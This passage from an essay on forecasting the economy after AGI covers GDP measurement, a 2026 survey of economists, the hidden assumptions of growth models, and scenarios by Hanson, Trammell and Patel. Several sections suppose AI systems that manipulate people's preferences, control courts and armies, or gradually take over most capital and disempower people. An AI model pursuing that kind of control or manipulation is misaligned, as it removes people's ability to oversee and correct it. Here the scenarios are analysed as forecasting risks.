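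If the string quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall further. The economy would then have the same food as one that had never invented string quartets, but a lower measured GDP. Real GDP therefore depends on the order in which things happen as well as on what people end up with.

This problem is easy to miss because GDP works well for most everyday comparisons. People in countries with high GDP usually live better than people in countries with low GDP, and decades with higher GDP have usually been better than those before them. Trammell's point is that when we compare possible futures, one with many new but slow-growing goods could be more prosperous than one with fewer goods and faster GDP growth. Better statistics wouldn't solve this. Some economists ask people how much money they would want to give up free software, which helps count things GDP leaves out, but the order of events would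 still affect the total.

According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting huge investments in equipment, while missing some of AI's wider benefits. For example, companies often record the cost of training a model as a running expense rather than an investment.

Trammell gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, beaches or human contact, will permanently limit GDP growth before the growth rate has risen more than tenfold. His median forecast is that growth will peak at about ten times today's rate, but he thinks a far higher peak, or growth slower than today's, is also possible. Even if GDP growth slows, the output of everything people can now make could explode. He recommends tracking energy consumption, rather than GDP, to see how quickly an economy is using up physical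 resources.

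## Recognising business as usual with a higher growth rate

Some forecasts assume that AI will do almost everything people can do, then describe today's economy with a higher growth rate. People still earn wages, households still own the wealth, and statisticians still publish GDP. Such a forecast is business as usual even if growth is 30 per cent a year. Most growth models likewise assume that today's owners, consumers and institutions remain.

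A forecaster may have good reasons for keeping them. The mistake is to keep them without considering whether they would last.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

The clearest evidence of the habit comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey about the American economy that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of very accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They took eight hours on average.

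They considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

- In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days. Robots can load a dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people.
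- In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in months or even days, and no freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform it. AI agents can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can do the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing as they go, and factory robots can do the most dexterous work.

An AI ability counts in these scenarios only if running the AI costs no more than a human professional's salary and the AI is about as reliable as the professional. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

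On average, economists gave a 14 per cent chance that a panel of experts would judge the rapid scenario the closest match to the world at the end of 2030. They gave the moderate scenario 47 per cent and the slow one 39 per cent. The next table shows how fast respondents expected the American economy to grow between 2045 and 2049. The ranges run from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th.

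| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0%) | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0%) |
| AI experts | 3.0% (1.2 to 5.3%) | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0 to 5.0%) | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0%) |

The economists' forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would make the American economy about a quarter larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. The economy has grown by roughly that much since 2016. No group's median forecast was close to 30 per cent annual growth, though a quarter of the AI experts expected at least 10 per cent in the rapid scenario.

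The economists' other forecasts describe a familiar society.

| Economists' median forecasts | Recent figure | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| White-collar share of the labour force | 20% | 22% | about 20% |
| Labour share of income | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth owned by the richest tenth of households | 71% | 75% | 80% |
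| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3% | 40% | 62% |
| Average life satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

Some of these changes are large but have precedents. For example, the richest tenth last owned 80 per cent of American wealth in 1939. It is odder that white-collar workers would make up the same share of the labour force as today, twenty years after AI had become better than them at office work. Median household income would be $100,000, only 24 per cent more than in 2023, while the economy would be about 2.3 times as large as in 2025. These forecasts are median answers to separate questions, so they may not be fully consistent.

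Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 of the experts their survey was meant to represent, and about 3 per cent completed it. Only two of the 69 economists who took part had been invited because they were well known. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference to the results.

### Why the forecasts stay close to history

In their written reasons, the economists said they expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, climate change, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, adds that some economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it.

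Most of these are reasons for delay, which should matter less as time passes. Yet in the rapid scenario the economists' median growth forecast rose only from 3.3 per cent for 2025 to 2029, before AI had reached the level described, to 3.5 per cent for 2045 to 2049. If slow adoption were holding back a much larger gain, growth should be well above its early rate by the late 2040s, unless adoption took many decades.

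The survey's design may also have kept forecasts close to history. The website displayed past data prominently next to each question, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied on it too much. Superforecasters cited past growth more than any other reason for their forecasts.

Beliefs about AI can change without much effect on growth forecasts. In February 2026, another panel answered a shorter version of the survey. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent in the main survey, but growth forecasts in the two surveys were similar. The panels had different members, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

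Official forecasts leave even less room for AI. Karger and colleagues compare nine forecasts for 2025 to 2029 from public bodies and private forecasters. Eight of them put American growth between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent a year, and the other, from the White House budget office, puts it at 2.8 per cent. For 2045 to 2049, the two available forecasts are 1.3 and 1.6 per cent. (The abstract gives 1.7 per cent as the typical long-run figure.)

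In the slow scenario, the economists expected 2 per cent growth in both periods. Most official near-term forecasts are therefore close to what economists expect if AI remains an assistant, and the long-run forecasts are lower. The agencies may have taken AI into account but expect ageing to hold growth back more than the economists do. But the Congressional Budget Office also projects that about 62 per cent of adults will be in the labour force in 2050, nearly the same as today. A government that plans with such figures makes little provision for even the moderate scenario.

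### Could good and bad outcomes cancel out?

Rapid AI progress could produce enormous growth or a catastrophe, and a moderate forecast might be a compromise between the two. Cunningham says a few people have defended their forecasts this way. He replies that their ranges should then be much wider and the bottom should fall when they assume rapid progress, but it generally rises.

The survey mostly supports him. For 2045 to 2049, the economists' 10th percentile rises from 0.4 per cent overall to 1.0 per cent in the rapid scenario, and the AI experts' rises from 1.2 to 2.3 per cent. The superforecasters' stays at 1.0 per cent.

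A small chance of disaster couldn't explain the medians anyway. A forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of collapse and a 90 per cent chance of 30 per cent growth still has a median of 30 per cent. To get a median of 3.5 per cent, the forecaster would have to put about half the probability on growth at or below that figure, and if many of those outcomes were disasters, the 10th percentile would be far below zero.

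However, the ranges can't show whether economists ignored the possibility of disaster, because they leave out anything less likely than one in ten. Cunningham takes the higher 10th percentiles to mean that economists believe rapid progress would raise GDP regardless, but they are also consistent with a 5 per cent chance of disaster.

Some respondents did consider ruin, but still described it as ordinary slow growth. One economist wrote that AI might destroy most of human civilisation, "thus reducing GDP growth to 0". Zero growth means output stays the same as the year before, whereas losing most of civilisation would cut output by well over half.

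Karger and colleagues broke down the variance of the growth forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. For economists' forecasts to 2030, 79 per cent of the variance came from each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and another 16 per cent came from disagreement between people about growth within a scenario. Disagreement about which scenario was likely contributed only 0.3 per cent. Their conclusion was the opposite of Cunningham's earlier argument that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

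But disagreement about AI can affect growth forecasts only if people expect AI to affect growth. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two invented forecasters, who expect growth of 8 and 6 per cent in the rapid scenario and about 2 per cent otherwise. Differences between scenarios account for 89 per cent of the variance in this example but 5 per cent in the real survey, because the economists surveyed expected fairly similar growth in every scenario. The survey result confirms that economists don't expect capable AI to change growth much, but it can't show whether they are right.

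Definitions may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, whereas AGI can do every task. The few tasks that only people can do might become weak links. Respondents who departed from the scenario's wording usually imagined better software and slower progress in robotics. Cunningham considers the scenario close to AGI but is unsure how much of the wider dispute is about what AGI means. Definitions matter less for the later forecasts because AI would have had about fifteen more years to learn the missing tasks.

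### What growth models keep from today's economy

Critics of this kind of economics make the more basic objection that its models of a world with AGI change parameters, such as the growth rate or the labour share, but keep a structure that AGI could itself undo. The assumptions behind that structure are so ordinary that authors rarely state them.

Economic models usually assume that only people consume. If AI systems owned property and had goals of their own, some of their spending would also count as consumption, which could reverse some of the models' conclusions. For example, the worry that automation might leave firms without enough buyers assumes that the machines don't buy anything for themselves.

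Economists also usually take people's preferences as given. Parents can change what a five-year-old wants, sometimes by pressure but often by explaining consequences or offering something new. If AI systems understood the world much better than adults do, they might influence adults in the same way. Forecasts that people will always pay for a human teacher or waiter assume that no seller of AI services will change that preference. Economists who treat higher consumption as a gain in welfare also assume that people's wants remain their own.

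Property rights depend on power. A person owns shares because a database records the ownership and a state can enforce it. Forecasts in which most income goes to the owners of machines assume that those owners can still defend their claims, even if AI systems run the databases, the courts and the army.

Models of competition assume that the competitors can be counted. A person is one worker, but an AI system can run as thousands of copies, and copies might merge or act together. This undermines a common argument about wages based on comparative advantage, which is that people will find work even if machines are better at everything, because the machines' time is limited. Suppose an AI system does a job twice as fast as a person and could earn $1,000 an hour elsewhere. It is then worth paying the person up to $500 an hour to do the job. But if another copy of the AI costs $1 an hour, the person's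 work is worth only 50 cents an hour. The principle of comparative advantage still holds, but nobody could live on the wage. Employers might not pay even that much, since working with a slow human colleague has drawbacks.

The line between capital and labour may also disappear. Firms can build and own AI systems as they do machines, but these systems also learn and make decisions as workers do. Sytsma's model counts AI agents as extra workers in the production function, although their owners would receive the income the agents earn. If the agents owned themselves, they would receive it instead, even though the production function would be the same.

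These objections matter much more for forecasts of wages, inequality and welfare than for Binder's calculation of how fast robots and factories could multiply. Those forecasts depend on who owns the machines, who consumes and who enforces the rules. Binder's calculation hardly depends on ownership, and it depends on consumption only through the share of output left for investment.

### Broader analyses and narrower claims

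One way for a forecaster to respond to the critique is to broaden the analysis. If the result depends on property rights, the forecaster has to ask who would govern after AGI, which leads to questions about political power and military technology. This is the right approach for anyone giving policy advice, but no single discipline can do it well.

The other option is to narrow the claim. A model can show what follows if owners keep their machines and people remain the only consumers, provided the author states those assumptions and doesn't present the result as a general prediction. Later accounts often omit such limits, and press accounts of Anthropic's $44 trillion scenario omitted some.

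The critics also use arithmetic to show how little we can conclude from a model that leaves many such questions open. If a model makes ten important assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

This figure holds only if the assumptions are independent, and it matters only if a single failure would overturn the result, and neither is likely. For example, if governments keep firm control of AI, property rights, human consumers and stable preferences all become more likely together. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that governments keep control, and each assumption is 95 per cent likely if they do and 25 per cent likely if they don't. Each assumption is then still 60 per cent likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold is about 30 per cent.

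| How the ten assumptions behave | Chance that the result survives |
|---|---|
| They are independent, and any failure overturns the result | 0.6% |
| They share a cause, as in the example, and any failure overturns the result | 30% |
| They are independent, and a quarter of failures overturn the result | 35% |
| They all hold or all fail together | 60% |

The result could also be true even if the argument for it fails. Anyone can lower the combined probability by splitting the assumptions into more parts. The same method counts against explosive growth. If each of Moll and Imas's five conditions for double-digit growth had an independent 60 per cent chance, the chance of all five holding would be less than 8 per cent. The arithmetic is best treated as a warning about confident conclusions, because it is a poor way to estimate how likely they are.

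Assumptions can also conflict, which makes their joint probability lower than the product of their separate probabilities. For example, a forecaster might calculate output as if AI were cheap enough to copy without limit, but calculate wages as if it were scarce enough to leave well-paid work for people. Those assumptions can't both be true, so their joint probability is zero.

### The case for expecting continuity

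Earlier predictions of upheaval have a poor record. People can now talk to almost anyone on Earth and look up much of human knowledge for free, but property, wages and consumer spending still work largely as before. The critics accept that economists were mostly right to keep their basic assumptions for earlier technologies, but argue that AGI is different because it could own things, make decisions and persuade people.

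Double-digit growth in a rich country has no precedent, which is evidence against it, but all of that evidence comes from economies that couldn't manufacture workers. In 1700, a forecaster could have ruled out 3 per cent annual growth in the world economy for the same reason.

Simple models also make mistakes easier to find. Jones and Tonetti, for example, state their assumption that nobody moves to the remaining work, so a critic can drop it and see how far the limit on output rises. A detailed description of society after AGI may contain just as many assumptions, but testing what happens when one is wrong would be much harder.

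The economist John Horton, whom Cunningham quotes, defends continuity on the grounds that experience with technology has been mostly very good. He expects the economy to be great for workers and consumers. Cunningham considers this a useful starting point, but notes that the United States has had an unusually good 90 years and that history includes many catastrophes. Horton himself doubts that economists have much insight into such large questions, and says that many of the best post-war economists were wrong about where the Soviet Union was heading.

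Academic publishing may also encourage economists to keep the usual model structure. Referees know how to judge a small change to an established model, but they can find far more to object to in a paper with AI consumers or uncertain property rights. However, journals also reward surprising results, and outside journals, dramatic forecasts attract more attention. These incentives are a reason to check a forecast's assumptions, but they don't show in which direction it is wrong.

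### Treating upheaval as the default

Some forecasters make the opposite mistake of expecting the most extreme outcome because they think AGI would overturn all present relations. The failure of an assumption doesn't show what will replace it. If property rights collapsed, AI systems might take over the factories and reinvest everything, which would speed up growth. Or owners might stop building for fear of losing what they built, which would slow growth down. Doubt about property rights should therefore widen the range of a growth forecast, not just raise its central estimate.

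A prediction of upheaval needs as much support as a prediction of continuity. The forecaster should specify which relation will fail, why, and roughly when. Cunningham gives this kind of argument for output, using a starting number of AI workers and their growth rate. For politics, he relies mainly on the view that political structures follow economic ones, so a radical change in the economy will probably change politics too. That is plausible, but it leaves open which institutions would disappear and how soon. Britain kept its Parliament and common law throughout the industrial revolution, although both changed a great deal.

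Some constraints hold in any society. Machines need energy no matter who owns them, and nobody can both consume and invest the same output. A forecaster who says that the future is unimaginable ignores these constraints for no reason and makes a claim that no evidence could count against.

### Checking a published forecast

One way to check a forecast is to list everything it holds fixed and ask what would keep each item fixed. The table does this for the economists' forecast of 3.5 per cent growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress, and for their other answers about that scenario.

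| What stays much as it is today | What could keep it that way |
|---|---|
| More than half of adults work or look for work | Laws that reserve jobs for people, customers who insist on people, or too few robots |
| Technology improves at an ordinary pace (2.5% a year), though AI can do years of research in months or days | Experiments, construction and approvals that take as long as they do now |
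| Robots don't rapidly build more robots | Lasting shortages of materials or energy, low investment, or bans |
| Households own the wealth | Courts and governments that AI systems and their makers can't override |
| People do the consuming | Laws against AI systems owning property, and owners who can control their AI systems |
| People's wants are their own | Effective limits on manipulation, or AI advisers that are loyal to their users |
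| American GDP remains a useful measure | A United States that still governs its territory and most of its industry |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some respondents whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth wondered whether industry in space would count towards American GDP, or whether the United States would still exist.

The scenario's 3.5 per cent growth figure is probably hardest to reconcile with its robots, which can already do the most demanding factory work. In Binder's slowest full calculation, which allows for consumption and construction delays, the physical output of an economy with such robots grows by 26 per cent a year. Physical output isn't the same as GDP, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

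Slow adoption is the most promising argument for forecasting moderate growth. If robots took as long to spread as electricity did, growth could still be moderate in the late 2040s. The forecast would depend on firms leaving most of the work to people for decades after machines could do it. Researchers could start testing this as soon as such robots went on sale, by measuring how many new factories used them.

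## Describing a world unlike any on record

A forecaster who no longer takes today's institutions for granted needs something else to reason from. No past society had machines that could do all its work, so there is no record of how such a society shares out wealth and power. Researchers have tried to describe one by changing a single assumption in existing theory, working out what physics allows, asking what competition would favour, or scaling up a past upheaval. Asking who would own the wealth is a good way to compare these approaches, because much else about life after AGI depends on the answer.

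### Changing one premise

The most detailed attempt, Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), changes one fact about technology and keeps ordinary social science. In Hanson's scenario, engineers can scan a human brain and run a working copy, called an em (short for emulation), on a computer. An em thinks and works like the person it came from, but anyone with spare hardware can make another. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, uses standard results from economics, physics and other fields to work out what would follow, and combines the results into one consistent scenario. Where he has to choose between assumptions, he picks the most likely one or one that keeps the analysis simple. For example, he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

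Hanson bases his conclusion about wages on supply and demand. Since firms can copy a trained em, competition pushes pay down towards the cost of running one more copy. He expects almost all wages to end up within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware, which is enough for an em to live on but too little for a human.

Other conclusions come from physics. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react. An em running 1,000 times as fast would react in a ten-thousandth of a second, during which light travels 30 kilometres. A signal has to go there and back, so two such ems would have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable delay. This is one reason Hanson expects most ems to live in a few dense cities.

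This kind of reasoning can show what follows from a premise, but not whether the premise is true. Hanson assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. That order now looks unlikely, because nobody has yet emulated a human brain, while AI systems built in other ways already write much of AI companies' code. In Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*, he says the future is important enough for a hundred books on a hundred scenarios that each have a 1 per cent chance. That argument justifies writing such a book, but not basing plans on the scenario it describes.

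Much of Hanson's work would still apply if AGI didn't take the form of ems, because he sorted his conclusions by the assumptions they need. In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) starts with what he expects of any large, rich future, such as bigger organisations and more specialised jobs. He then adds what would follow from any robots that can replace workers and be copied in factories, including the collapse in wages. Finally, he assumes that the robots are ems, which fall in love and gossip because people do. His conclusion about wages therefore applies to AGI of any kind, while his chapters on em marriage and religion apply only to ems.

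Hanson's answer to the ownership question also belongs to the middle group. People could no longer live on wages, but their land and shares would become very valuable. If the world economy doubled every week, a typical portfolio would too, and even small savings would soon be enough to live on.

### What patient owners would end up with

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel examine those portfolios more closely. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars or other shocks interrupt it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because building up capital used to lower its returns and raise wages. If robots can do the work, this correction disappears and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

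Differences in saving then matter far more than they do today. An owner's wealth after n years is

starting wealth × (1 + return × share of income reinvested)ⁿ.

The table compares two owners who start out equally rich, one of whom reinvests half of all income and the other 90 per cent.

| Yearly return | Wealth after 20 years, reinvesting half | Wealth after 20 years, reinvesting 90% | Patient owner's share of their combined wealth after 20 years | After 40 years |
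|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 60% | 68% |
| 30% | 16 | 119 | 88% | 98% |

Owners must avoid ruin as well as be patient. Suppose an investment triples the money put into it in half of all years and loses all of it in the other half. On average it returns 50 per cent, yet an owner who puts everything into it every year will soon have nothing. Someone who puts in a quarter of their wealth each year ends up 12.5 per cent richer after one good year and one bad one, and no other fraction does better in the long run. The Kelly rule is a formula that gives this fraction. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule eventually own almost everything.

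The initial distribution of wealth matters too. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. About half of that poorest half's wealth is in property, typically a home, which would contribute almost nothing to an economy of robots and data centres. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. For American incomes before redistribution it is 0.42, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation might raise the coefficient to about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

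Trammell and Patel recommend a steep, progressive tax on capital. In the example with 30 per cent returns, a yearly tax of about 9.4 per cent on the more patient owner's wealth would be enough to keep the two owners equal. The tax would be hard to collect, because investors can put new capital in countries that tax it less. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital as the other after about eight years at a 5 per cent return, but after only about a year and a half at 30 per cent. They therefore think that only strong international coordination could make the tax work.

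### If owners lose their property

All these figures assume that the owners still have their assets at the end. If someone took everything after 20 years, the owner who had reinvested half would by then have spent about 15 times the starting wealth, and the owner who had reinvested 90 per cent only about 13 times.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi lists the premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. He accepts that their conclusion follows if people remain the main owners of capital and if others respect that property indefinitely and on any scale, but he sees no reason to expect either. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law in a world of superhuman AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

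A forecaster can drop the premise and recalculate, as in the example of the owner who loses everything. The result shows how much depends on property rights, but not how likely those rights are to survive. Standard economic models usually assume they are enforced, so any evidence about their survival has to come from elsewhere.

### What physics allows

Some questions about the far future don't depend on who is living in it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, asks what machines the known laws of physics would allow, regardless of who builds them or when. He calls this exploratory engineering. As in the first stage of ordinary design, the engineer picks a task and designs a machine for it using well-established physics and the known properties of materials, though building the machine may require tools that nobody has yet.

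Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) gives his example of the rocket. In the early twentieth century, people understood the physics of rockets but couldn't build large ones. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the main formula in 1903:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel).

Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, and reaching orbit takes about 9.4, including the speed lost to gravity and air resistance. The rocket must therefore be about 8.5 times as heavy with fuel as without it. This is difficult but possible, and easier if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way up. The calculation was sound in 1903, although no workshop at the time could have built such a rocket.

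A working design puts a lower limit on what future technology can do, since engineers may later find something better. Physical law sets the upper limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for a state close to that upper limit, in which a civilisation has nearly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. The idea lets a forecaster reason about where technology could end up without knowing how it would get there. *Drexler's Law* states that physical technology evolves towards those limits. But this is a prediction about what people will do, and no design can prove it. War or a ban could stop the process long before technology reaches the limits.

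The method also can't show when anything will happen. Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, accepts that physics allows factories that build things atom by atom, but finds no argument in Drexler's work that they will arrive suddenly. The same designs are consistent with progress continuing at today's pace for several centuries, or at a tenth of that pace for millennia. In 2013 Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go. (At a constant pace, his percentages give about 60 to 240 years.) One reader replied that machine intelligence could do the remaining work much faster, and most forecasts since then have been about that possibility. Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions*, a write-up of Drexler's ideas, also warns that the time needed is unknown.

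Engineers may also be too confident about subjects they haven't studied as carefully. Drexler expected that abundance would leave countries with little reason to fight over resources. Hanson objects that people who become richer usually go on wanting more, and that countries with less energy or worse designs would still feel poor next to the others. Drexler's calculations about machines are careful, but they aren't evidence for his views about what would satisfy people. In AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he now suggests starting from good outcomes of advanced AI and reasoning backwards to what would bring them about. That is a sensible way to choose goals, but finding a path to a good outcome doesn't mean anyone will take it.

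Physics limits how long the returns in the ownership example could last. Covering all the world's land with Binder's solar film would supply about 330 times as much energy as people use today. If energy use grew as fast as the patient owner's wealth, it would reach that level after about 24 years. Wealth could keep growing if people found more valuable uses for the same energy, or if industry moved into space. Otherwise returns would fall, and owners of anything in fixed supply would take a growing share of income. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5 per cent of income today, and presume that this share would rise to 100 per cent as the world approached technological maturity. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and by then the pasture might be better to own than the house.

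### What competition would favour

A forecaster can ask which people, firms or machines would multiply fastest, and whether anything would stop them from displacing the rest, without knowing what any of them want. Hanson reasons this way about the long run. He thinks rich societies can keep habits that don't help people survive or multiply, but that competition will eventually remove those habits and make most individuals poor again.

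Bostrom drew a darker conclusion in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Minds that spend time on play, art or friendship might lose out to minds that only work. Competition could then produce a rich and technologically advanced civilisation in which nobody enjoys anything. He thought only a single coordinated authority, which he called a singleton, could reliably prevent this.

The same reasoning changes the ownership example. In Trammell and Patel's scenario, machines own nothing. Suppose instead that AI systems can own property and start with 1 per cent of all capital. All capital earns 30 per cent, and AI systems reinvest all their earnings while people reinvest half of theirs.

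| Year | People's wealth (start = 1) | People's share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 16 | 90% |
| 40 | 268 | 42% |
| 60 | 4,384 | 6% |

People become enormously richer and still lose control of the economy, even if nobody steals from them or wishes them harm. If people reinvested 90 per cent, they would keep more than half of all wealth for nearly 200 years rather than about 37. Energy limits would probably slow growth before year 40 and delay the results in the last rows, but the machines' share would keep rising as long as machines reinvested more than people did.

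Trammell and Patel expect patient savers to end up with most of the wealth if nobody redistributes it. They think it might instead go to the people with the most children if governments capped inequality. A group averaging three children per couple grows 1.5-fold each generation relative to a group averaging two. It would need five generations, or about 150 years, to gain the sort of lead that the patient saver gains in 20 years.

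Such arguments are strongest when the differences are large, when heirs or copies inherit them, and when nobody has the power to interfere. One or more of these conditions can fail for a long time. For example, birth rates in rich countries have been low for generations, even though parents with more children leave more descendants. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent unlimited copying of ems, but thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

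Unlike standard economics, this approach can be used to examine whether property rights would survive, by considering who would gain from respecting them. Hanson argues that the gains would be large. Societies today could kill their retirees and take their savings, but they don't, partly because doing so would threaten institutions that everyone else relies on. He hopes that people could become the retirees of a robot economy. Competition between countries is another reason to respect property rights, since investors would move their factories away from a government that confiscated property.

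*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposing case. States and economies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in those roles, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests even if no AI system seized power. Jan Kulveit applied this to property in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. Human control of a state depends on human officials and soldiers, the possibility of revolt, and elections, and he expects AI to weaken all of these at about the same time as it replaces workers. He also thinks AI systems would end up owning most capital, because they would understand new kinds of investment before people could.

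Trammell and Patel offer one answer in the essay itself. Power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and technology may spread the ability to destroy widely. Kulveit replies that engineered viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that a government facing such threats would have a reason to control its population more tightly. His reply seems stronger, since people gain little protection from making a threat that mostly endangers themselves.

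Both sides could be right that somebody will enforce property rights, but everyone else's property is at risk if AI systems and the people who control them could take it without making one another fear for their own. Retirees are hard to single out because nearly every worker has parents and expects to grow old. Hanson's comparison with retirees fits ems fairly well, since they would also retire. An AI system that never ages doesn't have that reason to care about the precedent. Zvi notes that societies have often seized the wealth of groups with little power while continuing to protect everyone else's.

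### Scaling up a past upheaval

Historical analogies are easy to find and misuse, but they are more useful when the forecaster states what is changing, by what factor, and what stays the same. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse do this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by asking readers to imagine that a century of scientific and technological change, from 1925 to 2025, had happened in a decade. Davidson's examples of electrification and mobile phones use the same factor of ten, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are mainly concerned with what would not speed up.

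If events had moved ten times as fast, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. A president elected for four years would have faced 40 years' worth of inventions, while children would still have taken 18 years to grow up. The comparison helps identify decisions that people would have to make in much less time, but it can't show what the inventions would be. It is also imperfect because experiments and construction wouldn't all speed up tenfold, and real changes might arrive in a different order.

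The Industrial Revolution suggests that people can keep their property and still lose relative wealth and power. In Britain, wealth and eventually political power shifted from landowners to a commercial middle class, although most landowners kept their titles. If a family's rents stay constant while the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, its share of national income falls to about a seventh of its original level after a century. If the same growth happened ten times as fast, this would take a decade. After AGI, someone whose savings are all in an ordinary house might similarly still own the house while everything else became worth far more.

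In other cases owners lost everything, as Russian landowners did after 1917. Zvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who says that ownership has not historically been robust to changes of this size. A forecaster can reach a comforting or an alarming conclusion by choosing Britain or Russia as the precedent, so a fair estimate would need a list of upheavals chosen before looking at what happened to the owners. Even that would leave out what is new about AI-driven growth, because in every past case the people who took over still needed other people to farm, fight and build.

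Analogies from outside history have the same problem more severely. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* makes this point about comparing automated industry with fruit flies, since anyone can counter with a different analogy. It describes exploratory engineering as closer to what the field needs.

### Predicting minds better than our own

All these methods may be useless if minds far more intelligent than ours shape the future. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that our existing models would no longer apply once superhuman intelligence was created. The reasoning is that anyone who could predict exactly what a more intelligent mind would do could do the same things, and would therefore be just as intelligent. Vinge's singularity is a limit on prediction, unlike the singularities in growth models, where a quantity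 becomes infinite.

The usual reply is that an outcome can be predictable even when the actions leading to it are not. A chess player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent over many games. The weaker player can't foresee the stronger player's moves, but can be fairly sure of losing. This prediction is possible because both players know the rules and what the stronger one is trying to achieve.

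The rules of physics may be nearly as well known. In an argument with Hanson that Zvi reports, Andrew Cote says that forecasts full of rockets and robots repeat the mistake of someone in 1850 who expected countries without coal to be poor forever. Hanson replies that people know much more now. The speed of light very probably limits travel, thermodynamics limits useful work, and physicists roughly know where the main sources of usable energy are. Hanson is persuasive about those limits, but Cote's example is a good warning about everything short of them, since the forecaster of 1850 would have been wrong about which fuels mattered, not about thermodynamics. Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides* makes a similar distinction between the limits of a technology and the limits of the possible, and gives the example of learned people who once dismissed heavier-than-air flight.

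Motives are harder to predict than physics. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, materials and security, so we can reasonably expect that capable AI systems would seek these things or that their owners would tell them to. But we can't infer from this how they would use these resources, because a mind that wanted to preserve human society might build the same power stations as one that had no interest in it. Vinge's objection is weaker against Hanson's ems, which are human minds running faster, than against AI systems that think in unfamiliar ways.

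More detailed forecasts therefore fail sooner. A limit on energy use could still hold when nobody can say which industries use the energy, but a claim about the best tax system would fail much earlier. Daniel Eth, whom Zvi quotes, says he has no idea whether taxing wealth or consumption would be better after AGI. Ownership might also lose its present meaning. Another reader of Trammell and Patel's essay pointed out that their conclusion requires wealth to mean the same thing before and after the change.

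### When two methods agree

Agreement between forecasts is evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 50 per cent chance, then finds an argument that would be three times as likely to succeed if the claim were true than if it were false. The chance rises to 75 per cent. A second, independent argument of the same strength raises it to 90 per cent, but one that rests on the same premise as the first should leave it close to 75 per cent.

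Hanson concludes that people who own capital would become very rich, and so do Trammell and Patel. Their agreement is hardly more convincing than either analysis alone, because both assume competitive markets and secure property, and both would be wrong if property were not secure.

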